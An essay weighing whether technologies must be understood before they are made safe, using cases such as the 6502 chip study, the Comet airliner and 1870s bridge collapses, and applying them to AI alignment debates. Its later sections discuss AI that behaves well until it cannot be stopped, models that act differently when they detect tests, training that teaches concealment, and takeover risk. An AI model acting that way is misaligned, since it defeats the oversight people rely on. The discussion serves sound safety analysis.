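Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested popular methods of brain research on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors and written a simulation that could run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as an animal's behaviours. They could record every transistor and remove any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with the neurons of a human brain.

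| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Groups that store data or invert signals | How the groups work together to compute |
| Removing transistors one at a time | Some that only one game needs | These transistors do simple jobs, such as adding, that belong to no particular game |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the screen | A few transistors that track brightness closely | The ones examined have no direct role in setting brightness |
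| Testing whether activity in one region predicts activity in another | The registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which stores results | The accumulator also affects the registers |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | The chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip carries out an instruction |

Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Jonas and Kording joke that a researcher who found a transistor that only Donkey Kong needed might have announced a "Donkey Kong transistor". Engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to an arithmetic unit and stores the result, but none of the methods recovered this.

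Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not a processor, but most of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has far fewer parts, only one type of transistor and no randomness. A more serious limitation is that they studied only the start-up of three games. They note that removing transistors might have been much more informative if the chip had repeated one arithmetic operation. Researchers who study neural networks can choose inputs that isolate a single operation.

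Jonas and Kording's experiment on the 6502 microprocessor also does not compare the effort needed for analysis and design. A small team designed the chip over a few years, while Jonas and Kording applied standard methods without using what they knew about computers. They write that if someone could guess the right structure, testing the guess would be fairly easy. For example, an analyst who knows how computers represent numbers could look for a circuit that adds them. Most people who know what to look for learned it from machines that engineers had built, which is some evidence that building comes first.

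The title of the study refers to a 2002 essay by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. In the satire, biologists obtain many identical radios, shoot them with metal particles and record which damaged part goes with which fault. They end up with a long list of important parts, but the list would not help them fix a radio that is out of tune and has no damaged parts. An engineer with a circuit diagram could fix it. Lazebnik therefore proposed the ability to repair a system as a test of understanding it. He meant finding the fault from an account of how the radio works, rather than replacing parts until the sound comes back.

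Biologists have built a bacterium that they could not fully explain. Clyde Hutchison, Craig Venter and colleagues started with a bacterium of 901 genes and looked for the ones it could live without. In 2016 they announced a version with only 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow on its own in a laboratory. Nobody knew what 149 of those genes did.

Their first attempt relied mainly on existing biological knowledge, and the cell did not live. They then disrupted genes one at a time to find which ones the cell needed, and went through three rounds of designing, building and testing. Sometimes two genes did the same essential job, so the cell survived losing either one but died if it lost both. Each gene therefore looked unnecessary when it was disrupted alone. Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake when they remove neurons one at a time.

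The finished cell grew but divided into irregular shapes. In 2021 James Pelletier and colleagues reported that restoring seven genes corrected this, though the exact functions of five of them were still unclear.

The minimal cell shows that people can build a working system from parts they do not understand. But those parts had already evolved to work together. The team mostly removed genes, and they needed a great deal of analysis to find out which ones could go. They did not need to explain what each gene did, because the specification required only that the cell grow.

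### Proteins designed before anyone could predict them

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Predicting the shape from the chain was an open problem for half a century, until Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved it for single proteins in 2020. But Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues had already designed Top7 in 2003, a protein of 93 amino acids with a shape that nobody had seen in nature. When they made it and measured its structure, its backbone atoms were on average about 0.12 nanometres from their intended positions, less than the width of most atoms.

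Designers could succeed 17 years before the predictors because they had more freedom. Someone predicting the shape of a natural protein must work with the chain evolution produced. Kuhlman and colleagues could choose a chain that would fold neatly, and Top7 turned out to be unusually stable. They still needed an approximate forward map. Their program alternated between choosing amino acids to suit a shape and adjusting the shape to suit the amino acids, using a rough model of the forces between atoms for both steps.

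Better prediction later made design much easier. Researchers who wanted a protein that binds to a chosen target used to make thousands of candidates, most of which failed. In 2023 Nathaniel Bennett and colleagues reported that screening candidates with prediction networks raised the success rate almost tenfold. The same year, Baker's laboratory published RFdiffusion, a design tool made by retraining a structure-prediction network to generate new structures.

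Design came before accurate prediction and later depended on it, so this history fits neither "build first" nor "understand first". The networks that make the predictions come from training that nobody can fully explain. The designers needed to know which shape a chain would take, but they didn't need a readable explanation of why.

### Engines, propellers and an airliner

The steam engine is the standard example of building before understanding. Thomas Newcomen built the first widely used one in 1712, but scientists did not work out the laws of thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, until around 1850. By then the best engines in Cornish mines got more than ten times as much work from a given amount of coal as Newcomen's had.

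The builders still understood some of what they were doing. Newcomen's engine depended on the weight of the atmosphere, which scientists had demonstrated in the previous century. In the 1760s James Watt measured how much steam a model of the engine used, and found that most of it went into reheating the cylinder after each stroke cooled it. Because of this finding, he designed a separate condenser, which let the cylinder stay hot.

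The engines in turn gave scientists something to explain. In 1824 Sadi Carnot asked how much work any engine could get from heat. The theory that grew out of the answer limits the useful share to

1 − T_cold/T_hot,

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in heat at 100 °C and gives it off at 40 °C can turn at most 16% of the heat into work. Raising the upper temperature to 200 °C raises the limit to 34%. No amount of tinkering could have shown that a 20% engine was unrealizable at the lower temperature, although years of failure might have suggested it.

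Engineers can also use systematic tests in place of a missing theory. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), the aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti describes how William Durand and Everett Lesley tested propellers at Stanford from 1916. No theory at the time could predict a propeller's performance accurately enough for designers. Durand and Lesley made dozens of models that differed in features such as blade angle and shape, ran them in a wind tunnel and published the results for aircraft designers.

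A little theory made these tests useful outside the wind tunnel. Two propellers of the same shape perform almost alike whenever V/(nD) is the same, where V is the speed of the air, n the number of turns per second and D the diameter. For example, the ratio is 0.67 both for a one-metre model turning 30 times a second in a 20-metre-per-second wind and for a three-metre propeller turning 20 times a second on a plane flying at 40 metres per second. Durand and Lesley could therefore infer a full-size propeller's performance from a model's without explaining how air flows around a blade. The rule breaks down when the tips approach the speed of sound, because the ratio leaves out an effect that matters at those speeds.

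The Comet, the first jet airliner in passenger service, shows what can happen when engineers try to fix a design without first explaining why it failed. One broke up near Elba in January 1954, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets, and engineers made dozens of changes to address the causes they thought likely, such as fire. Flights resumed in March. About two weeks later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

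Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment then put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin to imitate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin split at the corner of a window. Repeated loading can crack metal that would easily bear the same load once, and the stress near such openings was much higher than the designers had calculated.

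The manufacturer had tested a section of cabin for this kind of damage, and it had lasted more than 15,000 cycles. But engineers had earlier tested the same section's strength at much higher pressure, which slightly stretched the metal around the openings and made it more resistant to cracking than the metal in the planes that carried passengers. Later Comets had redesigned cabins with thicker skin and rounder windows, and manufacturers stopped using the same specimen for both tests.

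Engineers built the Comet before they fully understood it, and they made it safe by building, testing and repairing. But the repairs they made without a correct explanation of the failures did not work, and a test that one section of the aircraft passed was misleading until someone explained why the section had survived.

### Did a quarter of the bridges fall down?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI safety needs theory as well as tests, and they use civil engineering as an example. They write that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. They cite David McCullough's history of the Brooklyn Bridge for the first number.

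McCullough makes a slightly different claim in a footnote that Thingfinder (2020), a blog, quotes in full. He writes that about forty bridges a year fell in the 1870s, "or about one out of every four built". His count includes bridges that fell in that decade but were built before it. The most notorious, at Ashtabula in Ohio, was eleven years old when it collapsed under a train in 1876.

The figure of forty a year probably comes from the engineer George Vose, who wrote in *Bridge Disasters in America* (1887) that at least forty bridges fell in the United States every year. He counted more than 200 railway bridges that had fallen in ten years and estimated that at least 200 road bridges had fallen too. He did not estimate how many bridges Americans had built, so the "one in four" must come from somewhere else.

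The figure of a quarter is also very unlikely to be right. If 400 collapses were a quarter of the bridges built, Americans built only about 1,600 bridges in the whole decade. They built 41,454 miles of railway in the ten years to the end of 1879, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. Even if all 1,600 bridges had been on these lines, there would have been only one every 26 miles, and none for roads. A cautious estimate of one railway bridge every five miles gives about 8,300 on the new lines alone. Two hundred collapses would be 2.4% of that, and some of the bridges that fell were on older lines.

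The comparison with modern bridges is also flawed because the modern rate is a share of all bridges in use, whereas McCullough divides the number of bridges that fell by the number built. Bridges have almost certainly become much safer, but nobody can calculate by how much from these numbers.

The record also does not show that the builders lacked theory. Squire Whipple had used scientific principles to design an iron bridge in 1841, according to *The Golden Age Of The Iron Bridge* in Invention & Technology. Vose thought engineers knew the strength of iron and the weight of trains and crowds well enough to work out by arithmetic whether most bridges were safe. He blamed dishonest builders, officials who bought the cheapest bridge, bad iron and inspectors who did not examine the bridges. One company promised that a bridge at Groveland, Massachusetts, would carry 3,000 pounds per foot, but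 built one that could safely carry less than a quarter of that. One of its spans fell in 1881 under a single team of horses and a little snow.

Heavier loads made matters worse. Railway Age's *Timeout for Tech* quotes the engineer George Morison as saying in 1889 that a loaded freight car had weighed 19 to 22 tons in 1870 and now weighed 32 to 45. In the synthesis notation, E had changed while S stayed the same.

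Vose does support Dalrymple and colleagues on one point, that passing a test can mean very little. He describes a road bridge that held a test load when it was new and collapsed less than ten years later under no more than half that weight. He wrote that five minutes of honest arithmetic would have condemned it on the day it was finished. So theory could have prevented many of these collapses, but only if someone had made the builders use it.

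Engineers also make up for what they don't know by adding a safety margin. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) gives the example of a bridge designer who keeps the computed force on each steel beam below the strength of the steel divided by a safety factor, such as 3. The paper proposes similar margins for AI agents, such as a safety zone of 5 metres around a machine. It also warns that choosing the factor will be harder for a system that learns from people, because the system and the people influence each other. For a quality such as honesty, it is unclear what quantity a designer would divide by the factor.

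### The case for a science of minds first

Nate Soares, who helped formulate the shutdown-button problem, argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that people have little chance of aligning AI smarter than themselves without a science of artificial minds. Early AI researchers tried to develop a theory of thinking and failed. Most developers now train huge networks on large amounts of data instead, and Soares expects that researchers will continue to learn little about how AI systems work from the fastest methods of making them more powerful.

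According to Soares, researchers could show real understanding of trained networks by writing small programs by hand that do part of what the networks do, and by predicting a network's strange failures before anyone has observed them. If several teams had a record of doing this, regulators could ask them which systems were safe to develop further. Without such teams, regulators will not be able to tell a real solution from a superficial one when one company points out that its model rarely says offensive things and another that its model has failed a test of its ability to deceive.

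Soares does not think a science of AI would be enough, because researchers who work out how a system works will also find ways to make it more capable, probably before they find out how to align it. Their theory would then have to be right the first time a powerful system had a real chance to take control. Soares illustrates the problem with Bob, who is made mock dictator of a town to test whether he could be trusted with a country. Bob knows the townspeople can still stop him, so his good behaviour there proves little. Soares would therefore prefer developers to stop altogether and look for a different route to advanced technology, such as making digital copies of human minds.

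A good theory can fail in new conditions. American physicists in 1954 understood nuclear reactions better than anyone understands a language model today, but they underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb they tested that year. They expected it to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, and it released about 15 million. Their prediction was wrong because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Fallout sickened people on inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

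People have often made things safer without understanding them first. Edward Jenner tested vaccination against smallpox in 1796, decades before scientists showed that germs cause disease. *The Old AI*, an essay on what early electricity can teach about governing AI, describes how deaths from overhead wires led New York to put its power lines underground. To do it, the city switched off most of its electricity for a while in 1889 and 1890, several years before anyone discovered the electron. Knowing that touching a wire could kill was enough reason to move the wires out of reach.

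A fix is easy to lose when nobody knows why it works. The Royal Navy largely eliminated scurvy after 1795 by giving sailors lemon juice, but nobody knew that the active ingredient was vitamin C. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, whose juice contained much less of it. This did little harm at first, because steamships had shortened voyages and sailors ate fresh food in port. Then scurvy struck a British Arctic expedition in 1875, and doctors began to doubt that juice had ever worked.

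A commenter on Soares's essay objected that the Wright brothers did not start from a finished science of flight. The brothers found that much of the published data on wings was wrong, made their own measurements and learned to steer by flying gliders. On this view, people who build and study neural networks are doing the science that Soares asks for. A defender of Soares replied that the Wrights understood flight far better than anyone understands language models. The defender compared current machine learning to ancient medicine, which had a short list of remedies that seemed to work.

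Both views are partly right. The Wrights learned by building, but they isolated one feature in each experiment, such as the curve of a wing, and so learned something about wings in general. Some work on neural networks is similar, including the experiments that change a model's beliefs about its grader, but training a larger model and finding that it scores higher usually doesn't provide this kind of general understanding.

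The historical examples refute the general claim that people must understand a technology before they can make it safe, but not the narrower claim that matters most to Soares, which concerns a system whose first serious failure might be the last. When a vaccine was ineffective or a wire was badly placed, many people survived and could try something else.

### The case for building, testing and repairing

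The alternative is to make AI safe the way engineers made most other things safe, by learning from failures in use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) argues that developers should base safeguards on real cases rather than on theory alone. It points out that accidents often come from mistakes in carrying out a design, such as poor testing or maintenance, which theorists tend to neglect. Economists repaired the American spectrum auctions in a similar way, by closing loopholes after bidders had found them.

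In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth agrees that people can usually succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. If this process works for AI, he writes, humanity will probably survive, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. In two familiar cases, AI might become powerful too suddenly for a second try, or it might deliberately behave well until it can no longer be stopped. Wentworth thinks the process can also fail in less exotic ways.

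Repairs can hide problems. In Wentworth's example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, and they remove the messages while the software keeps failing silently. He fears that training a model on human ratings does the same thing, because it rewards whatever the raters fail to notice. Something similar happened in Google DeepMind's experiment on debate training when the judge had no critic to help it.

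Testers also may not know what to look for. Suppose an AI system designs a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build at home. It works perfectly, and nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Asking another AI system for a list of dangers helps only if people can judge the answers. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy mix gunpowder. One adviser says the powder will explode, another says it lets the enemy see distant places, and the lord knows too little to tell who is right.

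Some harms also appear too slowly for a short laboratory test to reveal them fully. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but slowly poisoned a large part of the world's population. This history supports his argument less well than he implies. Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, and several workers making the additive died in 1924. The following year, public health experts warned the US government about the risk to the public. As with the bridges, people had knowledge that could have prevented much of the harm, but the industry carried on.

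The last difficulty Wentworth raises, taken from Paul Christiano, is that some results are hard to measure quickly. A campaigner can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to measure. But someone helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her has no quick way to measure whether the help was good. Finding out what people want is part of the problem in alignment, while in most engineering they already know.

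These arguments show that the loop can fail, but not how often. They apply most strongly to a loop that uses only ordinary behaviour as feedback, and researchers can extend it by changing what they observe. Anthropic's researchers did this when they weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests. The Comet investigators did something similar when they put the plane in a tank instead of inspecting it for visible damage. But someone has to suspect a problem before designing such a test, so the fusion generator remains a good objection.

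Even if a very powerful system must work the first time, developers may still learn a lot from weaker ones. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, asks whether they could start with an AI system that mostly accepts correction and carefully improve it until it always does. It describes trying to build a superintelligence this way as reckless and probably unsuccessful. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* explains why even an ordinary engineering problem might be fatal. An inventor who forgot the brakes on a steam-powered vehicle could add them to the next one, but a comparable mistake with a superintelligence might kill everyone.

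The case for building, testing and repairing depends on three conditions: failures must be visible, people must still be able to respond to them, and someone must find the real cause. The Comet met the first two from the beginning, but the third only after a second plane had crashed. Today's AI systems mostly meet the second, since people can still switch off or retrain a model that misbehaves. But only some of their failures are visible, and developers often retrain a model without looking for the cause.

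### Missing failures and missing comparisons

A list of successful inventions that came before their theories cannot show how often building first succeeds, because it leaves out the failures. Newcomen's engine is famous because it worked. The many inventors who tried to build perpetual motion machines also started without thermodynamics, and every one of them failed because such machines would violate its laws.

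Old structures give a similarly distorted picture. According to the historian Robert Jackson, the Eads Bridge in St. Louis is the only one still standing of the great bridges built across the Mississippi and Missouri in the 1860s and 1870s, and engineers have altered it extensively. Judging the period by this bridge would overrate its engineers, but not every lost bridge counts against them, since railways replaced many that had not collapsed simply because trains had become heavier.

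Records of failure have gaps too. Vose complained that the public noticed a collapse only if people died. In 1879 a span of a railway bridge at Wilmington, Illinois, fell under a train of empty coal cars, and nobody commented because nobody was hurt. Engineers can learn as much from a harmless collapse as from a deadly one, but only if someone records it. AI developers similarly choose whether to publish failures they find before releasing a model.

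The larger problem is deciding which past technologies AI resembles. People built steam engines before they could explain how they worked. Physicists, however, worked out the theory of the chain reaction before they built the first nuclear reactor in 1942, and they predicted closely how large it had to be. In medicine, useful treatments can come long before explanations, but some treatments adopted without an explanation will be harmful. Each of these cases resembles AI in some way, and people tend to choose the one that supports what they already believe.

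Unlike an iron bridge or a steam engine, a trained model can behave differently when it detects a test, and retraining it may teach it to conceal a fault. The closest precedents may be organizations and people, such as companies that cheat on emissions tests or officials who behave well until they gain power. Societies have managed both with audits, laws and divided authority, without a science that explains any particular person's mind. Those methods assume that nobody involved is vastly more capable than everyone else.
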